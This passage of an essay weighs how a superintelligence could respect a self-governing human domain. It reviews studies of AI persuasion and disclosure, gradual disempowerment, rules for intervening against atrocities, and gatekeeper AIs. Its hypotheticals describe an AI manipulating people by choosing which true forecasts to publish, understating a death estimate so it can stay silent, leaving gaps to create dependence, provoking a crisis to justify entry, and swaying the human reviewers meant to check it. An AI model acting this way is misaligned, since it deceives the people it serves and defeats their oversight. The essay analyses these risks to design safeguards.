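| 43 of the same debaters | 8 more hours practising with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately, and none was larger than the AI's average effect.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This result matters because effects on opinions and effects on behaviour need not go together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an earlier paper by some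 of the same researchers, had found this, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well for both humans and machines. So these models did not need special insight into psychology, because they could produce more material than a person can type.

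Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

In an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes an AI persuasive, using 19 models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, again with a control group. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points, and they estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9. Training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and instructions to rely on facts raised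 it by 27%. Building a model with ten times as much computing power added only 1.6 points.

Telling the model about the person it was talking to added 0.4 points on average. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI with detailed knowledge of every citizen could talk anyone into anything. But the model received only basic personal information, such as age, political party and a stated opinion, and a superintelligence could collect far more and use it over years.

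Not every study finds AI more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference (a standardised gap of 0.02, where 0.2 usually counts as small). Results varied widely between studies. The search ended in May 2025, the oldest model was GPT-3, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The newer experiments use stronger models in live conversation, so they supersede this finding more than they contradict it.

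A separate team, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), has since found a similar effect in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They used a newer model with 60 issues and the most effective instructions from the 2025 study, and moved the opinions of British adults by 12.6 points. This figure is probably somewhat high, because they chose issues on which the earlier chatbots had done well and compared opinions before and after the conversation without a control chat.

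Some people also say they would vote differently after talking to a chatbot. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* describes experiments in which chatbots argued for election candidates. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, cautioned that people may not vote the way they say they will.

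All these experiments used short text chats between present AI models and volunteers who were paid to take part, and so had a reason to finish them. Nobody knows whether the effect would build up over years of daily conversation. There may also be limits to how far anyone's mind can be changed, in which case a superintelligence might not persuade much better than today's models, though even a small effect is enough to decide a close vote. A superintelligence could also choose the topic, audience and timing, which the experimenters fixed.

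### Persuasion and manipulation

A guarantee would probably let the AI persuade people but not manipulate them. Manipulation means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of giving them reasons. The AI models in these experiments gave a great many reasons, so it is hard to say whether they were persuading people or manipulating them.

Some of the evidence suggests that people were moved by the number of claims without exercising much judgement about whether those claims were true. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. In the 2025 study, about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16% on average.

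Yet the number of claims also predicted how well the human persuaders did, and few people would call a debate manipulation. The follow-up survey is further evidence against manipulation, because psychologists expect opinions that people adopt without much thought to fade sooner, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is wrong because it hides its purpose. To test the effect of disclosure, they showed one group a label saying that the text came from an AI. Another group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The label alone made no difference, probably because nearly everyone had already guessed that the text came from an AI. Adding the instructions halved the shift in opinion, to 6.3 points, compared with no disclosure.

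In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a few general sentences warning people that AI models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the AI's effect on people's attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

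Warnings worked less well on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When a search engine placed those titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was also told to hide the promotion, 40.7% still picked a sponsored title, and only about one person in seven noticed any bias. Shoppers want a recommendation, which may be why they are less on their guard than people arguing about politics.

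A duty for the AI to state its purpose would therefore be worth including in a guarantee, since it takes almost no effort and may halve the effect. However, the disclosures in the experiments were true because the researchers had written the chatbot's instructions themselves. People in the domain could not read a superintelligence's purposes that way and would have to trust its statement. Even a completely candid AI could still win the argument. By the definition above that is persuasion, but people who lost every argument to it for fifty years would have little control over their own affairs.

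### Choosing what to say, and when to say nothing

The distinction between persuasion and manipulation depends on how a message affects its reader. It doesn't cover the choice of which message to send, and that choice was enough to change the outcome of the dam vote even though both forecasts were true.

An AI can influence a protected domain even by staying silent. Suppose it foresees that a blight will ruin the domain's wheat in the autumn. If it warns the farmers, they plant something else and the government survives. If it doesn't, the price of bread triples and the opposition wins. The AI affects the election either way, because it knows where each choice leads and has to pick one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a present-day version of this power. Companies that supply the most persuasive AI could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will not argue for,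 even if both sides have equal access to the models.

Keeping quiet is not normally interference. If an AI does not know what its silence will lead to, the silence seems to be interference only if the AI owed the domain a warning. The International Court of Justice similarly held that the United States could stop sending aid to Nicaragua. This test is much less convincing when the AI keeps quiet in order to change the domain's government. The difference lies in the AI's reasons, which the people in the domain cannot see.

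The inhabitants could instead take away some of the AI's discretion. The guarantee might require it to warn them of anything likely to kill more than a hundred people and to volunteer nothing else. The AI would still know what its silence would lead to, but it would no longer be choosing between the outcomes. However, only the AI can estimate the deaths. To keep quiet about the blight, it could put the figure at 99. The inhabitants could detect this only by comparing many estimates with what happened later, and disasters are too rare for that to work quickly.

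### Four designs for the channel

The inhabitants of a domain have some control over how much content reaches them and could limit it in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies much more than its persuasiveness, so for influence on a mass audience, the amount people see can matter more than how persuasive it is.

**Closed border.** If no messages pass at all, the AI cannot argue with anyone inside, and it stays silent because of a rule, not as part of a plan. This protects self-government better than any other design, but people die whenever the AI knows a cure that they lack. The border also can't stay completely closed. The domain needs some way to complain that its air is getting warmer and to receive a reply, and without any exceptions, people who emigrated could never write home or come back. Parents of a dying child would know that a cure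 probably exists on the other side, and smugglers would offer to fetch it. To keep the border closed, the domain's own government would have to search and punish its citizens, perhaps severely.

With a fixed library, the AI could hand over all its useful knowledge on a single day and then never communicate again. It could not adapt the text to later events, and its predictions of readers' reactions would become less reliable with every decade. But it would still choose what to include, and fixed text also persuades. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message written by an AI had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A slight slant in a history book might go unnoticed for a generation.

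A library written by an AI also goes out of date. If a new disease appears after a domain has looked up its answers for forty years, few researchers may be left who can find a treatment, and people will ask the AI for a second edition. An AI that wanted to be asked would have a reason to leave gaps in the first. The domain could avoid the AI's slant by relying instead on a library of what humans published before advanced AI, but it would then lose the AI's cures.

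**Answers only on request.** An AI that speaks only when asked can still influence the inhabitants through its choice of answers. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people asked a chatbot for help finding a book, and it steered them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who researches the effects of AI on society, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a person's existing leanings, so that people become more confident without having learned more.

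In a conversation, the AI can also ask questions. *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, describes a Yale University study of about 2,500 American chatbot users before the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers found that a chatbot's choice of questions affected what people told it, and therefore what it later recommended. After users described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The study did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased.

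A stricter version would forbid the AI from asking anything and allow only answers that are hard to slant, such as the number of homes a reservoir would flood. That would help, but most questions people want to ask an AI have no such answer. The AI could also still influence people by refusing to answer. And if one party asked the AI how to win an election, its rivals would have to ask too.

**Human review of everything admitted.** A board of inhabitants could read each message and let in only what it approved, but the reviewers would then be the first people the AI had to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues write that a badly designed AI might use persuasion to influence the judgement of people who audit AI. Professional fact-checkers would spot more false claims than the volunteers did, but the AI could still choose which accurate articles to send. If it can submit any one of 1,000 accurate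 articles each day, its choice carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, and reviewers who check only for accuracy remove none of it. Like the elected office that inspected the AI's forecasts, the reviewers would need to know what the AI had not sent.

One clear benefit of review is that it is slow. Present models lost their advantage in persuasion when they had to write at a human pace, so a review board that admitted a few pages a day might hold them to the level of a good debater. This might not work on a superintelligence, which could do more with fifty well-chosen words than today's models do with three hundred. The board would also have great power, since it would decide what everyone else was allowed to know.

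A domain could combine these restrictions, for example by accepting only automatic disaster warnings, numerical answers to its own questions, and a small amount of reviewed text with the AI's purpose stated at the top. Some influence would still get through, and the guarantee would have to specify how much the inhabitants would accept in return for what they learned.

### How people could become unnecessary

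Trade could also weaken a domain's control of its own affairs without anyone persuading its inhabitants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI tried to take it. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. This dependence gives people an influence they rarely notice because it has never been absent.

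About 60% of American output is paid to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Because workers spend what they earn, companies make what workers want. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition forces even reluctant companies to use it, wages shrink, and companies gradually shift to producing for whoever still has money, which may be other machines.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear along with that community. If AI systems write, spread and select ideas among themselves, a ruinous belief can persist without healthy people to sustain it.

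States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lives on the profits of AI companies and uses machines as police does not need people for these roles. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The three systems also cannot be relied on to correct each other. If the state taxes AI companies to support people without work, those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

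Their case rests on history and economic reasoning, not on measurements of the process. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. A society in serious decline might not be able to sustain AI development. That limit would do little to help a protected domain, though, because AI would develop outside it and a collapse inside would not slow that development.

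### Whether a border keeps it out

A domain where no AI works avoids most of this mechanism. Its farms, courts and police stations still need people, so whoever runs them has to keep those people reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay comfortable but lose their share of influence over the world. With a protected domain, people accept that loss of influence everywhere outside the border in the hope of avoiding it inside.

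Imports can bring the mechanism back into the domain, because a weaver undersold by a machine loses her job wherever the machine is. But if imports must be paid for, the domain can buy from the AI only as much as its exports pay for. If exports pay for 5% of what the inhabitants consume, imports can replace only about 5% of what they would otherwise make, and some of the people who lose their jobs can work on the exports. A superintelligence would probably want very little that humans make, so there would be little trade.

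Gifts have no such limit. If the AI supplied 60% of what people consumed for free, the work that used to produce those goods would end, and no export industry would replace it. If the government distributed the goods, it would be in much the same position as the ruler of an oil state, who depends more on oil than on taxpayers. An AI that gave goods away might therefore undermine self-government faster than one that demanded a lot in return.

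Medicine would be the hardest gift to refuse. The free pill in the earlier example left the domain without doctors, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process that starts sooner, when people stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take over the work. This could happen even behind a closed border, if students believe the border will open one day.

Knowledge might be a safer import than goods, because the domain needs the recipe for a drug only once but needs new pills every month. The recipe makes people independent only if they understand it well enough to fix problems with it. If the AI gave them a power station design that no one could understand, they would have to go back to the AI for every repair.

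Rivalry inside the domain would increase demand for imports. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to hand more and more work to AI for fear of falling behind other states. If the domain contained several countries, each would worry that its neighbours were importing more, and limits on imports would hold only if all the countries agreed to them and could check on one another. A single government for the whole domain would avoid this problem, but political parties and companies would still compete.

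The domain could focus its limits on the jobs that give people leverage over their government. It might import medicines and machine tools but no robot police, automated judges or tax collection systems. These limits would be much easier to enforce than a ban on all trade, and they would protect the power that inhabitants most need to keep. They wouldn't be enough on their own if Kulveit and colleagues are right that losing influence in the economy leads people to lose influence over the state.

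### Small countries that depend on large ones

Many self-governing countries depend heavily on others. Singapore imports more than 90% of its food, and Iceland has no army and relies on its allies for defence. Both still run their own affairs, so a guarantee that treated every import as a loss of self-government would require more independence than real countries have or seem to want.

But these countries have protections that a domain might lack. Singapore buys its food from many suppliers that compete for its money, and its officials can test a shipment of rice and understand a contract. A domain that dealt with a single superintelligence would have one supplier, which might not need anything in return and whose products nobody could fully inspect. Several competing AIs would restore part of the protection, provided they didn't all benefit from the domain's weakness.

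The comparison with Singapore also fails because Singaporeans' work pays for their imported food, so importing it has not made them unnecessary. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe begins when people's work no longer pays for what they need. A domain that lives on gifts is more like a country that sells oil and buys nearly everything else from abroad, and the rulers of such countries tend to answer less to their citizens.

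One way to measure dependence is to ask how long the domain could manage if every import stopped. The AI would gain little by threatening to cut off supplies if the domain could last ten years, but it would hardly need to make the threat if the domain could last only ten days. Some philosophers would call the second case domination even if the AI never made the threat. To stay near ten years, the domain would have to store medicines and seed, keep some old factories running and go on training people in methods that the AI had made obsolete. This would cost money every year and look wasteful as long as supplies kept arriving. Voters would have to keep paying surgeons to practise operations that a free pill had replaced, for example, and an AI that wanted the domain to depend on it could wait for them to stop funding such precautions.

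## Intervening to stop atrocities inside the domain

People who govern themselves can use that freedom to kill one another. Suppose the domain's government starts rounding up a minority and shooting them. If the guarantee has no exceptions, a superintelligence that could stop the killing within minutes has promised not to. If it has an exception for atrocities, the AI may enter whenever it judges that one is happening or about to happen, and the inhabitants may be unable to check that judgement. (Building weapons or a rival AI is a separate matter, because it also endangers those outside.)

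States have faced a version of this choice, and people have died whichever way they chose.

### Rwanda, Kosovo and Libya

In 1994 the UN had troops in Rwanda, and its officials and some permanent members of the Security Council knew that people connected to the government were planning a genocide. The Council refused to act, according to the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001). Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN troops, asked for permission to seize weapons caches, and his superiors refused. Hundreds of thousands of people died. In the Carnegie Council's *The New Killing Fields* (2002), a public discussion, the journalist Peter Maass described a later study in which American and European generals agreed that perhaps 5,000 soldiers could have stopped the genocide as it began.

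Five years later NATO bombed Serbia to protect ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, without the Council's approval. Critics alleged that the bombing caused more killing than it prevented. Its defenders thought that Kosovo would otherwise have suffered like Bosnia, where Serb forces massacred thousands of people at Srebrenica in 1995. Nobody can settle the argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened if NATO had stayed out.

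The UN Security Council approved the 2011 intervention in Libya and the Arab League endorsed it, as Nardin recounts in *From Right to Intervene to Duty to Protect*. The intervention was meant to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Rebels overthrew and killed him within seven months, and by 2014 rival Libyan governments were fighting a civil war that the intervention had helped make possible.

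### How bad is bad enough

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that, as a general rule, a free country should not help another people overthrow its own rulers. He thought the only good evidence that a people was ready for free government was that enough of them would risk their lives for it. He also thought that freedom given by foreigners would not last, because the people who received it had not learned to defend it.

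Mill allowed exceptions in which neighbours could impose a fair compromise on a civil war that neither side could win. They could also help people whose rulers depended on foreign troops, because outside force had already upset the local balance. The balance in a domain could easily be upset in the same way. If a dictator there rules with surveillance equipment that the AI supplied, the AI has already taken a side, and Mill's reason for staying out no longer applies.

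Mill also denied these protections to "barbarians", who he thought had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would prepare them to become one. He had spent his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India. A superintelligence would probably see a far wider gap between itself and humans than Mill saw between Britain and India, so a guarantee based on his principle has to drop that exclusion.

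Mill's argument about liberty applies poorly to massacres, since people who are killed cannot learn from the struggle. The political philosopher Michael Walzer follows Mill on wars of liberation but, as Nardin explains, does not require the victims of a massacre to prove that they can fight for themselves. Walzer allows armed intervention against acts that "shock the moral conscience of mankind" (*Just and Unjust Wars*, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention*).

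Walzer sets a high threshold for military intervention. In the Carnegie Council discussion he said that Argentina's generals had probably killed more people than died in the World Trade Center attack, yet nobody thought of going to war against them, and he agreed that political and economic pressure was more appropriate. He has been less consistent about timing. In 2002 he defended the bombing of Serbia as a kind of pre-emptive strike, made before the worst had happened. But in *Arguing About War*, Walzer (2004) said that only massacre, ethnic cleansing or mass enslavement "in progress" justifies sending in an army. The two statements are consistent only if "in progress" includes an attack that is visibly about to happen.

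The 2001 commission, which Canada set up after Rwanda and Kosovo, proposed six criteria for military intervention. There should be a just cause, meaning large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing that is under way or imminent. The intervener should have the Security Council's authorisation (right authority), mainly aim to end the suffering (right intention), have good grounds for thinking that milder measures would fail (last resort), use the least force that will work (proportional means) and not make matters worse (reasonable prospects). The commission ruled out military action over systematic racial discrimination, the jailing of political opponents or a military coup, and suggested sanctions instead.

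In 2005 the UN's member states adopted a version of this idea. Their declaration, reprinted in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1*, covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The states said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a government "manifestly" failed to protect its people from these crimes. They left out some of the commission's proposals, according to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*.

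An AI would behave differently depending on which text its builders gave it. The commission counted mass deaths from a government's neglect as a just cause for intervention. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if a domain covering the whole Earth refused the AI's cure, the AI could argue that the domain had crossed the commission's threshold. It could not argue this from the 2005 list, because refusing a cure is not one of the four crimes. But the list does include crimes against humanity, which under the International Criminal Court's definition include apartheid. It would therefore cover a racist regime that the commission would have met only with sanctions.

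The commissioners declined to say how many deaths count as large-scale, because they expected few real disagreements. A guarantee should probably give a number anyway, because an AI that may choose the number can enter the domain more or less when it likes.

### When stopping a massacre is easy

Nearly all these writers assume that intervention means war. Nardin gives two replies to the worry that a right to stop genocide will grow into a right to stop every abuse. Force is destructive and often fails, and a rule that allowed it for routine abuses would deny political communities the right to run their own affairs. If a superintelligence could disarm an army overnight without hurting anyone, only the self-government argument would still apply.

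Much of the commission's caution would disappear too. The commissioners expected the requirement of reasonable prospects to rule out action against any permanent member of the Security Council, because such action would start a larger war. A superintelligence would have reasonable prospects against anyone. And if it could prevent even a single murder without collateral damage, the proportionality requirement would not stop it from policing every street.

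The ease with which a superintelligent AI could intervene also makes staying out harder to excuse. Walzer compares states to highway police, who stop speeding cars when they can but let one go if chasing it would endanger other drivers. On those grounds he accepts that nobody will go to war for Tibet. An AI that could safely stop every massacre would not have that excuse, and if it stopped one but not the next, people would reasonably ask whether it was biased against the second group of victims.

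States can also sometimes check one another. Walzer's *The politics of rescue* describes the hope that, in multilateral decisions, each government will veto the others' selfish plans. A lone superintelligence would gather the evidence, judge it and carry out the intervention itself. The commission found it hard to get neutral evidence even about human wars, in which the parties often invent facts to mislead outsiders. Many people suggested the Red Cross as an impartial reporter, but it refuses the job because it has to stay out of political decisions.

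The AI could help cause the emergency that permits it to intervene. If it can decide an election by choosing which true forecast to publish, it can probably push a tense city into a riot in the same way. People in the domain could also provoke an emergency. The commission warned that rebels who expect outside help may use violence to attract it. A guarantee could forbid the AI to act in any crisis it helped cause, but that would abandon innocent victims.

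### False alarms

If outsiders have to wait until the killing starts, some people will die before anyone intervenes. The commission therefore accepted intervention before any killing when there is clear evidence that large-scale killing is likely. An AI that modelled the inhabitants closely would have a great deal of evidence and might be very good at forecasting.

Suppose that 1 political crisis in 1,000 ends in an atrocity. The AI correctly predicts 99% of the atrocities, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of the other crises. These rates are invented, since nobody knows how well a superintelligence would do. Out of 100,000 crises, 100 end in atrocity and the AI predicts 99 of them. The remaining 99,900 end without one, but the AI predicts an atrocity in 999 of those. If it intervenes every time it predicts an atrocity, the needless share is

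999 / (999 + 99) ≈ 0.91

or about ten interventions in eleven. A domain with ten crises a year would face one atrocity a century, and the AI would enter needlessly about once a decade.

Whether that is too often depends on how drastic the AI's intervention is. Preventing an atrocity that would kill 100,000 people justifies ten needless public warnings. But if the AI intervenes by replacing the government, the inhabitants needlessly lose control of their country every ten years.

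Predictions of atrocity are much more reliable if the AI waits for a visible sign, such as the weapons caches Dallaire reported. Suppose the AI may act only after militias have stockpiled weapons and radio stations have started naming targets, and that 1 in 10 of those crises ends in atrocity. When the same predictor forecast an atrocity, it would then be right eleven times in twelve. This requirement is close to Walzer's distinction between pre-emptive war, against an attack already on its way, and preventive war, against a distant threat that may never arrive.

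A credible exception would also deter atrocities, since few people would start a genocide they expected a superintelligence to stop within the hour. Deterrence is probably the best argument for an exception, but it would also raise the share of interventions that are false alarms. If it reduced atrocities to 1 crisis in 10,000, about 99 of every 100 interventions prompted by the same predictor would be needless.

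The inhabitants could not learn from experience which interventions were needless, because no massacre follows either a successful intervention or a needless one. Walzer wrote that the lives saved by rescue in advance would be "speculative and statistical". Measuring the AI's accuracy properly would require letting it make predictions without anyone acting on them, which means letting some massacres happen.

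### From testimony to rule

The commission wanted governments to consider less intrusive measures before more intrusive ones. A guarantee could follow the same principle by listing the steps the AI may take and requiring stronger evidence for each harsher one.

| Remedy | What the AI does | Effect of ten needless uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Publishes evidence of the killing | Ruins reputations, perhaps topples a government | Somebody else has to act |
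| Asylum | Takes in anyone who reaches the border | Very little | Victims have to get there |
| Guaranteed exit | Opens and protects a way out | Breaks the government's control of its border | The killers keep the land |
| Shielding victims | Guards people where they are, or disables weapons | Disarms lawful police and soldiers | May have to last for decades |
| Rule | Governs in the inhabitants' place | Ends self-government ten times | May never end |

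Testimony would not have been enough to stop the genocide in Rwanda, where people with the power to act already knew about it. Testimony also works only if people believe it. A superintelligence could fake a convincing film of a mass grave, so human observers would have to be able to inspect the site it named.

Sanctions come before force on the commission's scale, but they suit a domain badly. The commission reported that blanket economic sanctions hurt civilians far more than they influence leaders. If the AI stopped a domain's medicine, for example, patients would die first. The commission preferred measures aimed at the people responsible, such as freezing their money.

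Human attempts to shield people from atrocities have gone badly when the protectors would not fight. Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a UN "safe area", and massacred thousands of Bosniak men and boys. Elsewhere in Bosnia, European troops sent to deliver aid became in effect hostages of the Serb forces that controlled the roads. An AI could keep protecting people under attack because it would have no soldiers to lose. Deciding when to stop would be harder, because a hated minority needs protection for as long as the hatred lasts.

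Protecting people from atrocities can turn into ruling them. Walzer first thought that a rescuer should remove the tyrant and leave quickly. By the mid-1990s he thought this unrealistic where many ordinary people supported the killing, and he reconsidered two arrangements from the age of empire. In a trusteeship, the intervening power governs on the inhabitants' behalf. In a protectorate, it puts a local group in power and then defends it.

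Human occupiers eventually go home because soldiers die, voters complain and money runs out. These pressures wouldn't make a superintelligence leave, so a guarantee that permitted any AI rule would need an end date. But Walzer saw that killers can lie low and wait out an end date. Letting the inhabitants vote to extend the date would be better, though people living under an AI's rule may vote the way the AI wants.

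### The right of exit

A right of exit means that inhabitants can leave the domain safely and be received elsewhere. It requires more of the AI than asylum does, because the AI must ensure that people can reach the border.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes the strongest case for relying on exit. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that he pictures a liberal society as a sea and the groups within it as islands. Each group makes its own rules and may enforce them on its members, and those who won't comply leave or are excluded. In his view, a group doesn't have to value freedom, and its members may live by beliefs they never chose. The society is still liberal as long as people can move between groups.

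Letting people leave a protected domain has the great advantage that the AI needs no theory of justice and no forecast, because the person in danger decides whether the danger is real. Someone who leaves needlessly harms few others and can return if the domain allows it.

Michael Otsuka, another philosopher, took the idea further in a thought experiment about an enormous archipelago, which Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) discusses. He suggested that if people could really leave, respecting their choices would require everyone to accept even an oppressive society as legitimate. No state makes leaving that easy, but a superintelligence might be able to give every emigrant a house, an income and neighbours who spoke their language. It could then say that anyone who stayed had consented to whatever happened to them.

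Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, criticized this reliance on exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up believing that their place is in the home. A woman with no money, little education and four children has the same formal right to leave as her husband but much less chance of using it. She may also love her family and her religion, and want better treatment without losing them.

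Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, make a similar objection to Kukathas. They argue that a right to leave is insufficient if it only forbids others to stop you, because people also need the capabilities to go. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, accepts that exit depends on the group a person leaves, the society they enter and their own position. For someone leaving a protected domain, the society they enter would be the most daunting of these. They would be moving from perhaps the only place that humans govern to one that machines run, and in Moravec's version might later be "eaten" there. Dividing the domain into several self-governing regions would make leaving much easier, because a dissident could move to another human society.

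Okin's objection creates a problem for any guarantee. A bare right of exit lets the AI stay out of the domain but fails the people who need it most. Making the right usable requires telling every inhabitant about it, educating girls whose parents object, and protecting relatives whom a dictator might punish. If the AI does all this, it is helping to raise the domain's children. Humans could do some of it instead. Human staff at a border office might interview every adult alone once a year and ask whether they want to leave. Since everyone would have to attend, a husband could not infer from his wife's attendance that she wanted to leave.

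The freedom to leave also does little against the worst crimes. In Rwanda, the killers moved too fast for most victims to escape. In ethnic cleansing, the perpetrators want the minority gone, so leaving can complete the crime. Even if an AI evacuated everyone quickly and humanely, the perpetrators would get the victims' homes. Evacuation would have to come with a right to return, and the AI would probably have to enter the domain to enforce it.

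Children are the hardest case, because a six-year-old's staying in a domain can't count as consent. Parents choose for them, and in some families the parents are the danger. But if the AI removes children whenever it predicts serious harm, false alarms will split up families. In 2008 Texas officials took more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of abuse and forced under-age marriage. Within two months the state's Supreme Court found that the evidence did not justify removing them all, and most went home. The abuse was real, and courts later convicted the sect's leader and several other men of sexual crimes against girls.

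A guarantee could promise every child enough education to know that there is a world outside the domain, and a private chance to leave at, say, sixteen. Those protections would not help a five-year-old with an easily curable illness whose parents refuse treatment. The domain's own courts could order the treatment, as courts in many countries already do. If they refuse, a guarantee that forbids entry except to stop atrocities would let the child die.

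### Who decides

The inhabitants could vote in advance on which crimes allow which remedies. This arguably best respects self-government, but a majority would write the terms, and the victims of atrocities are often a minority. The vote could let each region or community choose a shield for itself, even if the rest of the domain objected. Later generations would need a chance to vote again. The guarantee could also allow intervention only when the people under attack request it. The commission treated the victims' support as a sign of right intention, but people under siege may be unable to send a request, and separatists might send one to win a war.

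A human court could check the AI's evidence and hear the accused government. But it might fail to act, as the Security Council did in Rwanda, or be bypassed, as the Council was when NATO intervened in Kosovo. A court would also be slow, and the killers could arrest the judges. The guarantee therefore has to specify what happens if the court cannot sit. Requiring the AI to stay out in that case would give the killers a reason to keep the court from meeting, while allowing it to enter would give the same reason to an AI seeking to intervene.

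Several AIs could decide together whether to intervene. If two AIs with the accuracy in the earlier example made independent errors and both had to agree before either intervened, they would catch 98% of atrocities and raise a false alarm in 1 crisis in 10,000. Only about one in eleven interventions would be needless, instead of ten in eleven. But AIs that learned from the same data would tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors matched exactly, the second vote would add nothing. The AIs might also share an interest in entering the domain and act on it, just as Walzer warned that a coalition of states can act for the particular interests its members have in common.

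How the decision is made could also depend on the remedy. The AI might offer asylum without anyone's approval. It might also shield victims at their request once the killing had visibly begun, but a human court would have to confirm that decision within a week. Otherwise the shield would end, and everyone involved would know that the people it had protected might then be killed.

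## Preventing a rival AI from being built inside the domain

If a domain's people refused outside help against atrocities, most of the harm would fall on them, but they could not contain the harm from a second superintelligence built there. The guarantee would not bind the new AI, which might take over the domain, then its neighbours, and then whatever the first AI had claimed for itself. Soares thought the risk of a rival gave an AI a reason to kill humans. Even an AI that wanted nothing from the domain would probably insist on an exception that let it stop a rival. Many inhabitants would want the exception too, because a rival would reach them first.

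After twenty years of building across the solar system, the first AI could probably defeat a rival that ran on a few warehouses of chips. But it would have to fight inside the domain or wait for the rival to come out, and by then the inhabitants might be dead.

### Gatekeepers and nannies

Tegmark's gatekeeper AI may interfere only as much as needed to prevent a second superintelligence, but this rule sets no upper limit on interference. If building a superintelligence takes an enormous data centre, the gatekeeper can watch a few sites from orbit. If a student could do it on a home computer, the gatekeeper would have to monitor every home, and the rule would allow it to.

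Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a guardian AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its work and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel called it a nanny because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up, and this AI would have to hand over control to a more intelligent one within 200 years. He admitted that he hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he saw the nanny, like government, as an offensive thing that human nature makes necessary.

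Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that human regulators cannot keep up. He also thought permanent limits on technology undesirable, so his proposed AI nanny has an end date. A protected domain is usually supposed to last forever, so its gatekeeper would have to be permanent. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers a nanny that holds back superintelligence forever.

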